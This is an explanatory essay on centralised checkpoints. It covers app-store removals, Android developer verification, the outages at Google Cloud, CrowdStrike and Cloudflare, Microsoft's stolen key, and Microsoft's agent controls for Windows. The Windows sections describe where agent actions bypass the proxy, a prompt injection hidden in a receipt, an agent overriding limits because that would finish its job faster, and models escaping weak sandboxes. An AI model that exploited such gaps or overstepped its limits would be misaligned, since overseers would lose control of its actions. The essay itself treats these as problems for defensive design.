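A government can suppress an app without finding its users or developer if one company can remove it for everyone in the country. Apple removed 1,474 apps at governments' demand in 2022, according to its transparency report, 1,435 of them in China. In 2024 the Chinese figure was about 1,300. Most were games that lacked a required licence, which is ordinary regulation by Chinese standards. A few removals mattered far more, such as those of WhatsApp and Threads, which Apple removed in April 2024 after China's internet regulator cited national security.

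App removals in Russia rose from seven in 2022 to about 170 in 2024. In July 2024, Apple removed 25 apps for virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to reach websites the Russian government has blocked. In 2021, Apple and Google both removed an app that advised opposition supporters how to vote tactically in a parliamentary election, after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. A company with staff and revenue in a country may have little choice but to obey such demands, so its good intentions offer little protection to the people who rely on it.

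The United States government has used similar pressure. ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people report sightings of immigration agents nearby. On 2 October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had demanded its removal, and Apple removed it that day without a court order. Apple said law enforcement had given it information about safety risks, and it told the developer, Joshua Aaron, that the app broke its rule against objectionable content. Bondi argued that the app put agents at risk of attack. Aaron compared it to apps that warn drivers of speed traps, and in December he sued officials, alleging that they had violated his right to free speech. ICEBlock had no Android version, so new users could no longer get it after the removal.

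Legislators have also started to give app stores and operating systems new duties. Utah (in March 2025) and Texas (in May 2025) passed laws that require app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. A California law passed in October 2025 requires operating systems, from January 2027, to ask for the user's age at setup and pass an age bracket to apps. Supporters prefer this to having every app collect identity documents, and one check probably exposes less personal data than hundreds. But the check also applies to apps that pose no risk to children. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, and compared it to requiring every bookshop to check every customer's age.

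### How much safer reviewed stores are

According to Google's annual security report for 2018, 0.08% of Android devices that installed apps only from Google Play had a potentially harmful app. The share was more than eight times as high, at 0.68%, among devices that also installed apps from elsewhere.

An independent study by Platon Kotzias, Juan Caballero and Leyla Bilge (2020) is consistent with this. It used a security company's data on 12 million Android devices over four months. About 0.6% of installations from Google Play were of unwanted apps, which include aggressive advertising software as well as malware, compared with 3.2% from other app stores. However, Google Play supplied 87% of all installations, so it was also the largest single source of unwanted apps, with 67% of them.

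Google has used larger ratios to argue for new restrictions. In August 2025 Google (2025) said it had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. (To *sideload* an app is to install it from outside the device's main store.) Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the ratio at over 90 times for "sideloaded sources". The two claims are worded differently, and Google did not say whether it was comparing numbers of apps, installations or infected devices. A count of malicious apps can be very high even if hardly anyone installs them, because criminals can make thousands of slightly different copies.

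Even good figures leave the cause uncertain. People who install pirated games from chat links probably take other risks too, so blocking those links alone would not make them as safe as the typical Google Play customer. A category such as "outside sources" also combines these links with carefully run stores. A store can count only the malware it has recognised, so any malware its reviewers miss makes it look safer than it is.

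The evidence still supports Apple and Google's claim that apps from a reviewed store are less dangerous on average, probably by several times. It does not show that there should be only one reviewer, and it does not separate the effect of reviewing apps in advance from the effect of scanning them on the phone, which Google does wherever the app came from. Google's scanner found 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025, according to Android Authority.

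### Google's registration of Android developers

Google's ratios were part of its case for *developer verification*. In August 2025 it announced that every app on a certified Android device would have to come from a developer registered with Google, even if the app was distributed outside Google Play. Developers have to prove their identity, usually with a government document, pay a fee and list the unique name of each app. They must also show that they hold the app's signing key, a secret they use to sign updates so that phones can recognise them. For an existing app, they do this by signing a copy of it, according to Google's *Register on Android Developer Console*.

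Help Net Security's *Android developers just got a new verification layer* reports that Google says it checks who the developer is and does not review the app's content. Google argues that a criminal whose malicious app is blocked can now return the next day under a new name, and that losing a verified identity would make this harder. That seems right for small-time fraudsters, but organised criminals can buy or steal identities, so registration may slow them down without stopping them.

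The first stage of Android developer verification took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It covers installations through seven stores, including Google Play and those of Samsung and Xiaomi (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google had planned to cover every installation source in those countries from that date. The worldwide expansion starts in January 2027 with the same seven stores and will reach all other sources over several months (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installations.

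F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for free and open-source Android apps, is one of the main opponents of Google's registration requirement. It builds apps from public source code, so users can be confident that the program they install matches the published code, and it does not ask who the developer is. According to heise's *F-Droid*, the project says that it cannot register apps on behalf of the people who wrote them or force volunteers to register with Google, and that the requirement will end the project in its present form. F-Droid checks what a program contains, while Google checks who is answerable for it. Google's check therefore excludes honest developers who want to stay anonymous, even though their apps would pass F-Droid's, and it might admit a fraudster with a bought passport whose app F-Droid would reject.

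F-Droid's language has since become much stronger. In a July 2026 post, it described the verification service that Google was installing on people's phones as a virus. Holwerda (2026) quoted the post with approval in *Android is almost dead*. The comparison is exaggerated, since the service checks registrations and does not steal data or money. But F-Droid's complaint that owners cannot disable or remove the service is serious, and resembles the objection to Sony BMG's copy protection.

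Google made several concessions. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without an identity document and share their apps with up to 50 devices, a limit Google raised from 20. People who want unregistered apps can use Google's "advanced flow". Google's *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) describes the steps. The owner turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone, waits a day and confirms their identity again. After that, the phone will install unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely, with a warning each time. Developers can avoid the wait by using the Android Debug Bridge, a programming tool, to install an app from a computer.

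The restart is meant to cut off a fraudster who is on the phone or controlling the screen remotely, and the day's wait gives the victim time to ask someone for advice. Saltzer and Schroeder had proposed the same kind of delay in 1975 for changes to a permission list. These steps address coercion fairly directly and leave the final decision with the owner. Forsythe supported them with a survey that put consumers' losses to scams at $442 billion a year, but that total covers all scams, and he did not say how much of it involved sideloaded apps.

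The campaign group Keep Android Open calls the advanced flow inadequate. It points out that Google delivers the procedure through Google Play Services, which the company can update without releasing a new version of Android, so it could later make the procedure harder or remove it. The group also fears that governments will demand the removal of lawful apps. Until now, a Russian whose VPN had disappeared from Google Play could install it from the developer's website. Once the rules cover every source, Google could block that copy too by cancelling the developer's registration, leaving the advanced flow as the main way to install it without a computer.

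## 2023 to 2025: Outages and stolen keys in shared checking systems

App-store owners used their power over other people's software deliberately, but checking systems shared by many organisations have also failed without their operators intending it. In 2024 and 2025, faulty rules brought down systems run by CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare. In 2023, intruders used a stolen key to get past Microsoft's login checks, and in 2025 a researcher found a flaw in those checks that exposed nearly every organisation using them.

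### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud rents out computing power, storage and software, which customers' programs use by sending requests to Google. A component called Service Control checks these requests against policy, including each customer's *quota*, the limit on how much of a service the customer may use. Service Control therefore does much the same job as the decision point in an agent layer. Ventrata, a company whose checkout and payments the outage disrupted, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

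On 29 May 2025, Google added code for a new quota check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time and saw no problems, but only because the code would not run until a certain kind of policy change arrived. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, suspected that Google's engineers had put too much trust in either the gradual release or the off switch they had built for the check. They had not given the check a *feature flag*, a setting that would have let them turn it on for Google's own projects first and then region by region.

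At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Each region has its own copy of Service Control and its own policy data, but quotas apply worldwide, so Google copies changes to every region within seconds. The new code tried to read one of the blank fields and crashed. Service Control restarted, read the same entry and crashed again. The regional copies gave no protection because they all had the same defect and received the same bad entry.

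Customers' requests to Google's services now returned errors. According to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*, machines and streams that were already running mostly continued, but customers had trouble inspecting, changing or enlarging them. An agent works almost entirely by making new requests, so the same failure in an agent layer would probably stop more of its work. Cloudflare, a separate company, also lost some services that day because its storage system relied partly on Google's cloud. Customers who had bought from both companies to spread their risk were therefore less protected than they appeared to be.

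Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had the off switch ready after about 25 minutes and had applied it everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all had to read. The copies lacked *randomised exponential backoff*, in which each copy waits a random and increasing time before trying again. Google had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and recovery in that region took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reports that the whole incident lasted seven hours and 27 minutes, because some products took longer to recover.

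The outage also took down Google's status page, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers could not tell what was wrong because they ran their monitoring on Google Cloud.

The off switch restored service by skipping the faulty quota check, according to Google's first account, as summarised in thenote.app's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* (2025). Google then promised to make this bypass automatic by dividing Service Control into isolated parts that fail open. Congdon thought this was a wise change for a single point of failure.

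Failing open is probably right for quotas. If the quota check is down for an hour, some customers will use more than their share, and Google can bill them or cut them back afterwards. But the system that includes Service Control also checks whether requests are authorised, and failing open there could let a stranger read a customer's files. Google did not list which checks would fail open. Separating the two checks at least makes it possible to fail open for quotas but not for authorisation, because when one program does both jobs, a crash in the quota code can stop authorisation as well.

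### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that monitors the programs on a company's computers and can block them. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

Falcon's detection rules describe suspicious behaviour by the values of certain fields. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that supplied the values provided only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody noticed the mismatch for nearly five months. The first rules of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, as did the 12 automated test cases, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. A separate program validated each new rule before release, but it was written as if Falcon would receive all 21 values.

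At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that did need the 21st value. Falcon tried to read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

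Those devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the wide effects to CrowdStrike's popularity with enterprises that run critical services. Geer and colleagues had worried about one dominant operating system, but a supplier with a far smaller share can do similar damage if its customers run such services. Regulators who look only at an agent gateway's overall market share could miss this risk.

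Google had repaired its service in its own data centres. CrowdStrike released a corrected file within 78 minutes, but a computer that kept crashing might not stay on long enough to download it. Restarting was enough for some machines. On others, somebody had to delete the bad file by hand, and might first need a recovery key if BitLocker had encrypted the disk. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of the number before the update.

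An enforcement point on the customer's own machine can keep working when a distant server fails, but may take much longer to repair.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between millions of websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and filtering out attacks. Its outage on 18 November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT, X and other services, and was its worst since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

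The company's bot-detection model gives each request a score, which websites can use to block automated visitors. The model reads a file listing the traits, or features, it should consider, and Cloudflare replaces the file every few minutes to keep up with new bots. That morning, engineers had changed the permissions on a database to make access control more precise. This caused the query that built the file to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, and Cloudflare's software had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the new file over that limit, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine in its network.

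Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles each request, to a new one, and both versions received the same bad file. The new proxy treated the oversized file as a fatal error, so visitors to the affected sites saw an error page. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots turned away large numbers of real people. Sites on the old proxy that did not use the scores in their rules were unaffected.

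This was an accidental trial of having two implementations. Both mishandled the file, but in different ways, and some of the old proxy's customers avoided disruption because of their own settings. With the old proxy, however, a website's rules could not easily distinguish a score meaning "probably a bot" from one meaning "the scoring is broken". An agent layer that uses a risk score should have a separate answer for "no score available", so that each customer can decide in advance how to handle it.

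Cloudflare's repair took longer than Google's. The engineers were introducing the database change gradually, so the query produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This made the fault harder to diagnose at first, because it looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down too, which made an attack seem more likely.

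Errors began at 11:28 UTC. At 13:05 the engineers reduced the damage by moving two internal services back to the old proxy, and at 14:30 they distributed an earlier, working copy of the file. The last services recovered at 17:06.

One of the affected products, Cloudflare Access, is close to a mediation layer, because it checks employees' identities before letting them into their company's internal applications. During the outage, most people who tried to log in got an error page. Access failed closed, so nobody whose login failed reached an application. People who had already logged in could keep working because Access relied on the result of an earlier check, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about.

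Cloudflare's email filter, by contrast, kept running after it lost one of its sources of information about senders. Its spam detection became less accurate, apparently without serious harm. Many customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel to work around the problem, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare bot test that had also failed.

### Rules that travelled faster than code

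All three companies had a careful process for releasing code and a much faster one for releasing the rules or data that controlled what the code did.

| System | How new code spread | How new rules or data spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Service Control | One region at a time | To every region within seconds |
| CrowdStrike's Falcon | Staff first, then early adopters, then other customers, who could stay one or two versions behind | Without staged release or customer control |
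| Cloudflare's network | Staff first, then growing shares of customers | To hundreds of cities almost at once |

The companies released code in stages, so they understood the danger, but they seem to have thought that rules were safer because they were only data. Even after its outage, CrowdStrike stressed that the faulty update was configuration data, not code. But a new rule can make existing code follow a path that has never run before. Google's defect had been in place for two weeks when the blank fields arrived, and CrowdStrike's had been in place for nearly five months when it sent out the faulty update.

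CrowdStrike released changes quickly to detect new attack techniques without waiting for a software release, and Cloudflare did so to keep up with bots that change their behaviour. On 5 December 2025, 17 days after its first outage, Cloudflare rushed out a change as part of its effort to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In its posts on the repairs, Cloudflare (2026) identified instant worldwide configuration changes as the common factor in the two outages.

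Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes were often useful but rarely necessary. In an agent layer, the main exception would be an order that removes permission, such as a kill switch for an agent that has started sending out salaries. The operator could give these few orders a fast route and limit what they can contain. A mistake in an order that can only turn off a named agent can do much less damage than a mistake in a general rule, though someone could still stop the wrong agent, or all of them.

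The weakness was also public knowledge, since CrowdStrike had published its analysis in August 2024, 10 months before Google's outage and 15 months before Cloudflare's. Both companies could have read it as a warning about their own systems.

### The stolen Microsoft key, 2023

Engineers noticed each of these outages within minutes, but the theft of a key can go unnoticed for much longer. When someone logs in to an online service, the identity system issues a token, a small file that proves who they are, and signs it with a secret key. Services that trust the signature let the user in, so anyone with the key can pose as other people.

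In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators linked to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a separate flaw in Microsoft's checks let the key open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. The key could also have opened some other applications. Microsoft thought the group had limited itself to avoid detection.

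The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It periodically replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to that process, to avoid causing another. It had no automatic alert for old keys. The Board found that the stolen key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had continued replacing keys.

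The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It noticed unusual access to its mailboxes in mid-June 2023, at least a month after the intrusion began, using a detection rule its staff had written. The rule relied on detailed logs that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Few if any other victims had these logs, and Microsoft could not provide them retroactively to customers who had not already paid. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge.

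Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key but had confirmed none when the Board finished its review. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation. It realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence for part of that explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024. In the meantime, customers were judging their own risk using the wrong account. The Board's independent investigation is unusual among these cases. The US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, and the fullest accounts of that year's outages come from Google and Cloudflare themselves.

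The Board recommended several ways to limit the damage from one stolen key. If each customer has its own key, a thief with one key can reach only one customer. If the keys change automatically every month, a stolen one soon stops working. A provider can also record every token it issues and refuse any that are missing from the record, as Google already did where possible. These measures are well suited to an AI gateway such as LiteLLM, but separate keys help much less if they are all kept in one vault and an intruder opens it.

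The Board also recommended that each provider use the same software library everywhere to check tokens, which went against the case for diversity. Microsoft's services had used several libraries, which made checking inconsistent and repairs more complicated. Schneier had argued, in discussing monocultures, that variety can give an attacker more places to look for a weak point. A common library with separate keys would avoid much of that problem and limit the reach of a stolen key, but a flaw in the library would still affect every service that used it.

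### The Entra ID flaw, 2025

Entra ID is Microsoft's identity system for organisations. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered a flaw that could have given an attacker full control of almost any organisation's Entra ID account. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema (2025) called it the most serious Entra ID vulnerability he would probably ever find.

An attacker could have acted as any user, including the most powerful administrators. They could then have reached the organisation's email, its files and whatever it ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, as well as BitLocker recovery keys stored in Entra ID. Customers' own access policies did not apply, and no setting would have blocked the attack. An attacker could have read much of the data in Entra ID without leaving a record. Changes were usually recorded, but they would have looked as if a legitimate administrator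 had made them.

A company could therefore have written excellent rules for its AI agents and still lost control of them. If an attacker can pose as the finance director, a gateway that correctly applies the director's permissions will approve the attacker's requests.

Mollema thought Microsoft's separate clouds for national governments probably could not be reached from its main cloud, because they use their own signing keys, but he had no access to test this. If he was right, separate keys protected these governments in a way that Google's regional copies had not protected its customers.

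Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because some of the possible activity left no logs. Practical 365's *Death by Token* (2025) pointed out that the flaw had gone unnoticed throughout the Secure Future Initiative, the security programme Microsoft announced in November 2023 after the key theft.

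The speed of the fix is an argument for shared systems. One company protected nearly every customer in three days, without customers having to install anything. If each customer had run its own identity software with the same flaw, some would probably still have it.

Benefits of this kind are rarely counted. Cloudflare can say how long its network was down, but nobody knows how many break-ins its fast rule changes have prevented, or how many attacks Falcon stopped because a new rule arrived within minutes. And if a thousand companies with separate checkers each lose theirs for an afternoon at different times, hardly anyone outside them hears about it. These cases therefore show what can go wrong in a shared layer and how far the damage can spread, but not whether shared layers do more harm than good.

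### Staged release, isolation and failing open

The three companies' shared remedy is to release rules gradually. Suppose 1,000 companies use an agent gateway, and the supplier tries each new rule on ten of them for half an hour. A rule that stops all work would then affect ten companies instead of 1,000. But a rule against an attack already under way would reach the other 990 half an hour late.

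The trial reveals a fault only if at least one of the first ten companies triggers it. If one customer in 200 uses the affected tool, a random group of ten will miss the fault about 95% of the time. Google's code release didn't reveal its fault for a similar reason, because nothing in any region had made the new code run. Suppliers therefore need to choose a first group whose work is varied, or replay recorded requests through each new rule. Cloudflare starts with free customers, which limits the commercial damage but could miss a fault in a feature that only paying customers use.

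Automatic monitoring will also miss a rule that works as intended but harms the customer, such as a block on rival mail tools. Another of CrowdStrike's changes is more useful against such rules because it lets customers choose when and where to install rule updates and subscribe to notes describing them. A company with the same rights over its agent gateway could try new rules on a few agents and object before the block reached the rest. But many companies will accept every update automatically, especially if they lack the staff to review them.

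Google shares quota data worldwide because, if its regions were isolated, a customer limited to 1,000 machines could start 1,000 in every region. It has promised to keep sharing the data but to roll out changes gradually, leaving enough time to detect problems. A mediation layer for AI agents would need to share data in the same way to enforce a worldwide spending limit, but a rule about which tools an agent may use could stay in one region until it had proved safe there.

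A checker can also go back to its last working rules when it receives a file it cannot read. Cloudflare's engineers did this by hand on 18 November, and the network now does it automatically where it can. Old rules are usually better than none, but they can restore a permission that someone has since withdrawn. An agent layer would be safer if it kept withdrawals in a separate list that going back to older rules could not undo.

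If no working rules are left, the operator still has to choose between failing open and failing closed. Cloudflare reviewed each product and chose based on whether reduced protection was better than no service. It chose to fail open for bot detection. The choice would be harder for a product like Cloudflare Access, where failing open could let strangers into a company's internal applications.

### Evidence from 2026

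Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026 that it had finished the work that would have prevented both of its 2025 outages. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them in stages and reverses them if monitoring detects trouble. Most internal changes no longer reach the whole network at once. Cloudflare has also split some services so that different groups of customers use separate copies. In one week in April, engineers started more than 50 staged releases of the system that runs customers' programs.

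During the outages, Cloudflare's own security checks kept some of its engineers from reaching the tools they needed for repairs. It has since created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using them on 7 April. A company that repairs its systems with AI agents would need something similar, because a broken mediation layer would stop the repair agents too. Each backup also bypasses the normal check, so it needs its own protection and log.

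This is the most detailed evidence that the remedies have been implemented, but it is Cloudflare's own account, and its claim about preventing the earlier outages concerns faults it already understood. Even a clean record since May would be weak evidence that the remedies work. If an outage as large as November's happens about once every six years, a network that had changed nothing would still have about a 91% chance of avoiding one for the next seven months.

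Google's record is harder to interpret. Google Cloud's incident history for AlloyDB, a database product that failed in June 2025, lists three incidents affecting several products between August and October 2026. Each was confined to one region or part of a region, and the longest, in London on 19 October, lasted just over six hours. This pattern is consistent with successful isolation, but most failures before June 2025 were also regional, and the list does not show whether Service Control now fails open.

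## 2025 to 2026: Windows and company gateways begin to check agent actions centrally

In May 2025 Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would get a checker built specifically for AI agents. Many companies were already sending their AI traffic through gateways on their own servers. Both provide direct evidence about AI, rather than an analogy with music players or phones, but their track records are still short.

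### The design Microsoft published in 2025

In Microsoft's design, agents can use apps, Windows features and online services through MCP servers called *connectors*. An *on-device registry* lists the connectors that agents on a computer can find, and a *proxy* checks and logs calls to those connectors. Each agent has an identity separate from its user's and its own desktop, called an *agent workspace*.

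Suppose an employee asks an agent to file an expense report, a task that also appears in Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025). The agent finds two connectors in the registry. The File Explorer connector comes with Windows and searches the computer's files, and the other comes from the maker of the expense program. The agent's search for receipts goes to the proxy, which verifies the calling program, applies the permissions and policies that govern it, and logs the exchange. Windows asks the employee for consent the first time the agent needs the employee's files.

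By default, connectors from the registry run under a separate account in a separate Windows session, so they can't directly reach the employee's saved passwords, settings or open windows. If a connector is malicious, or follows an instruction hidden in a receipt, it should do less damage than a program with all of the employee's access.

The workspace is for the many programs that have no connector. The agent clicks and types there as a person would, while the employee keeps working on the ordinary desktop. Because the agent has a separate identity, a log can show whether the employee or the agent deleted a file. NIST warned in 2020 that authenticating software agents was an open problem, and separate identities partly address this problem.

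### Actions that do not go through the proxy

In May 2025 Microsoft wrote that all MCP traffic between clients and servers would go through the proxy. By November its description covered only communication with connectors from the registry. That description doesn't cover traffic to MCP servers that an agent starts itself or connects to directly, as coding tools commonly do.

Other actions don't use MCP. An agent that clicks "Submit" in the workspace makes no tool call for the proxy to check, so the workspace's account and folder permissions limit what it can do instead. An agent can also delete files without a connector by writing and running a short script.

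A connector's own traffic is another gap. According to Microsoft, a connector in the separate session can still access the internet. The proxy may log the agent's call to the expense connector, but in the published design, the data the connector then sends to its maker's server doesn't go through the same check. A complete log of connector calls might still not show where the connector sent a receipt.

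Developers often distribute connectors as *MCP bundles*, a simple package format that can't yet run in the separate session. Microsoft blocks the registry from accessing directly installed bundles unless the user turns on the setting "Reduce protections for agent connectors". The setting is meant for testing, but a user who wants one bundled connector to work has a reason to leave it on.

Coverage is also partial outside Windows. *Governed MCP*, a paper about a different checker, withdrew a claim of full coverage after measuring that 43 of 59 paths went through it. A company can therefore depend on one component for most of its agents' work, and lose that work when the component fails, without getting the complete checking that was the reason to depend on it.

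### Execution containers

Microsoft next addressed code that agents write and run. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), published in June, introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer lists the files and network addresses that a piece of code may use, and Windows blocks access to anything else while the code runs. The agent doesn't control the list and can't add to it.

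Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gave the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may edit the site's files and read the live server's configuration, but may not change that configuration. Even if the agent decides that changing it is the quickest way to finish the job, the container is designed to block the change, whichever tool or script the agent uses.

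MXC offers several levels of isolation. *Process isolation* is quick and confines code within the user's own session, which suits coding tools. *Session isolation* gives the agent a separate account, with its own clipboard and input devices, and suits longer jobs. Microsoft also plans to offer small virtual machines, because researchers have found that language models are getting better at escaping weaker sandboxes.

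A container comes closer to complete mediation of files and network access than the proxy does, because it checks the access itself and doesn't depend on the agent using a particular protocol. However, it has little information about the task, a weakness that Surapani and colleagues found in checks close to the resource. It can stop the coding agent from changing the server's configuration, but it can't distinguish a good edit to the website from a bad one.

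Containers also protect only against agents whose developers use them. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) listed OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the products that supported MXC in October, with Anthropic's Claude Code and several others expected later.

Microsoft intends to connect the containers to products that many companies already use to manage their staff. Entra would supply the agents' identities. Intune, which companies use to control settings on employees' computers, would distribute the rules, and Agent 365 would let administrators monitor and govern agents in one place. In June Microsoft promised a preview of the Agent 365 connection for July, but in October it still described the controls for agents on people's computers as coming soon.

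| Part of the design | What Microsoft had released |
| --- | --- |
| Registry and proxy | Public preview in November 2025, with documentation still marked prerelease in May 2026 |
| Agent workspace | Private preview in November 2025 |
| Execution containers | Early preview in June 2026, general release in October 2026 |
| Container rules through Intune | Due "soon" as of October 2026 |
| Windows 365 for Agents, which runs an agent on a separate PC in the cloud | Public preview in November 2025, general release by June 2026 |

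Microsoft seems to have shifted its emphasis from the registry to containers. *The secure, open platform for AI and agents*, an older Microsoft page for developers, puts the registry first. The current version, *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, leads with containers and doesn't mention the registry. The omission doesn't mean Microsoft has dropped the registry, but the registry is the part of the design that most resembles a single checkpoint, and it shows the least sign of a general release.

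### Who sets the rules on Windows

Microsoft decides which connectors the registry will show to agents. In May 2025 it said developers had to sign their code, give the package a verifiable identity, declare the privileges it needed, have its interfaces tested for security, and keep its tool definitions fixed while it ran. With fixed definitions, a connector that a user approved as a receipt search cannot later change its description to tell the agent to send files elsewhere.

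Microsoft said these requirements might change, and the criteria it published in November were shorter. They covered signing and identity, declared capabilities, and containment, but did not mention security tests. The change may have helped honest developers. It also shows that Microsoft can revise the criteria without anyone else's agreement.

*Ignite 2025 enabling agentic workflows on Windows* (2025), a blog post by a writer who had worked on MCP's development, compared the registry to an app store for agent capabilities. The comparison is partly fair because one company sets the conditions and can revoke a signature. But the registry is still very different from Apple's App Store. An ordinary app's installer can add a connector, and people can add others from the command line. The published criteria also don't include a commission or require a Microsoft employee to approve each connector.

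Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes agent features that are off by default and that only an administrator can turn on, for everyone who uses the computer. In later preview versions, users can choose whether each agent may always open six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures, must ask every time, or may never open them.

A company's IT department can turn off connectors or the workspace, set a minimum security level for connectors, and read logs of what the connectors did. One of Microsoft's stated principles is that administrators should have no special access to an agent that acts for someone else. If Microsoft follows this principle, an employer could restrict an employee's agent without being able to take it over.

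In May 2025 Microsoft promised that users would approve each pairing of a client and a tool, but file permissions in the preview are less precise. Users grant file access to the *host*, the app they are talking to, and every connector that the host uses gets the same access. If the employee lets an assistant open Documents so that the expense connector can find receipts, a travel connector in the same assistant could read Documents too. Since connectors can access the internet, a malicious one could send the files away without triggering another file access request. This is an inference from two documented features and not a reported attack, but it would defeat much of the purpose of asking for consent.

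### Nadella's argument for controls outside the model

Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella made a broader case for checks of this kind in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He pointed out that engineers can trace an ordinary program's behaviour to particular lines of code, but not a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them act on important systems. Nadella thinks companies should have one model check another, but on its own that leaves one opaque system monitoring another.

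Nadella proposes treating every advanced model as an *insider risk*, as a company would treat a capable employee with access to important systems. Even a well-meaning employee can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control. Companies have long managed this risk by verifying employees' identities, limiting their privileges and logging what they do. He wants the same controls on models, placed outside the model so that they don't depend on its cooperation.

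Nadella listed seven principles, including using more than one model for important work, keeping records that nobody can tamper with, and telling the people affected when something goes wrong. He also wants an emergency brake so that an authorised person can always stop a model in the middle of a task, as Constantin reported in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026).

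Nadella traced his approach to a 1970s principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions. This roughly matches the first two requirements that Anderson set for the reference monitor in 1972. Nadella didn't mention the third, that the mechanism be small enough to test completely, which would be hard to achieve for anything that depends on the whole of Windows.

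An operating system is still a good place for some of these controls. It already decides whether a program may open a file, so it can apply a rule to code that an agent has just written, even though that code would never pass through a gateway for tool calls. Because connectors are signed, Microsoft can also block a malicious one on many computers at once, which most Windows users have no security staff to do for them.

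Microsoft sells many of the controls that Nadella recommends, and he argues mainly for independence from the model. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A company could follow that advice, switch freely between OpenAI and Anthropic models, and still depend on Microsoft for its agents' identities, rules, containers and logs. Nadella also says that no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence needed to judge it, and the same reasoning counts against giving one supplier control of both.

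He does say that organisations should be able to decide for themselves what a model can access. That would protect customers against a supplier that writes rules for its own benefit, provided the supplier's software lets them override those rules.

### How the three risks apply to Windows

Much of the Windows layer has been in preview for most of its existence, so how it would behave in a serious failure or a commercial dispute has to be inferred from its design.

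The containers run on each computer, and the proxy apparently does too. A fault in a distant data centre would therefore not necessarily stop every agent, whereas Google's faulty policy data stopped requests around the world. Session isolation can use either an Entra identity or one created on the computer, and an agent with a local identity could probably keep working if Entra were down.

The danger is greater when Microsoft or a company sends a faulty update or rule to many computers at once. A bad rule could stop all of a company's agents, much as the Windows update of August 2024 left some computers unable to start Linux. Microsoft did not say in its 2025 announcements whether the proxy blocks or allows a call it can't check. For now, an employee whose agent stops working can usually file an expense report by hand, but when a company's agents run unattended overnight, nobody is there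 to take over.

Microsoft has a conflict of interest over the registry because it sets the criteria and also makes Copilot, which competes with other companies' agents. The documented evidence so far suggests that Microsoft is open to competitors. It named Manus and Anthropic's Claude among the agents that use its File Explorer connector, and OpenAI helped to test the containers. Google has a similar conflict over the agent functions it is building into Android.

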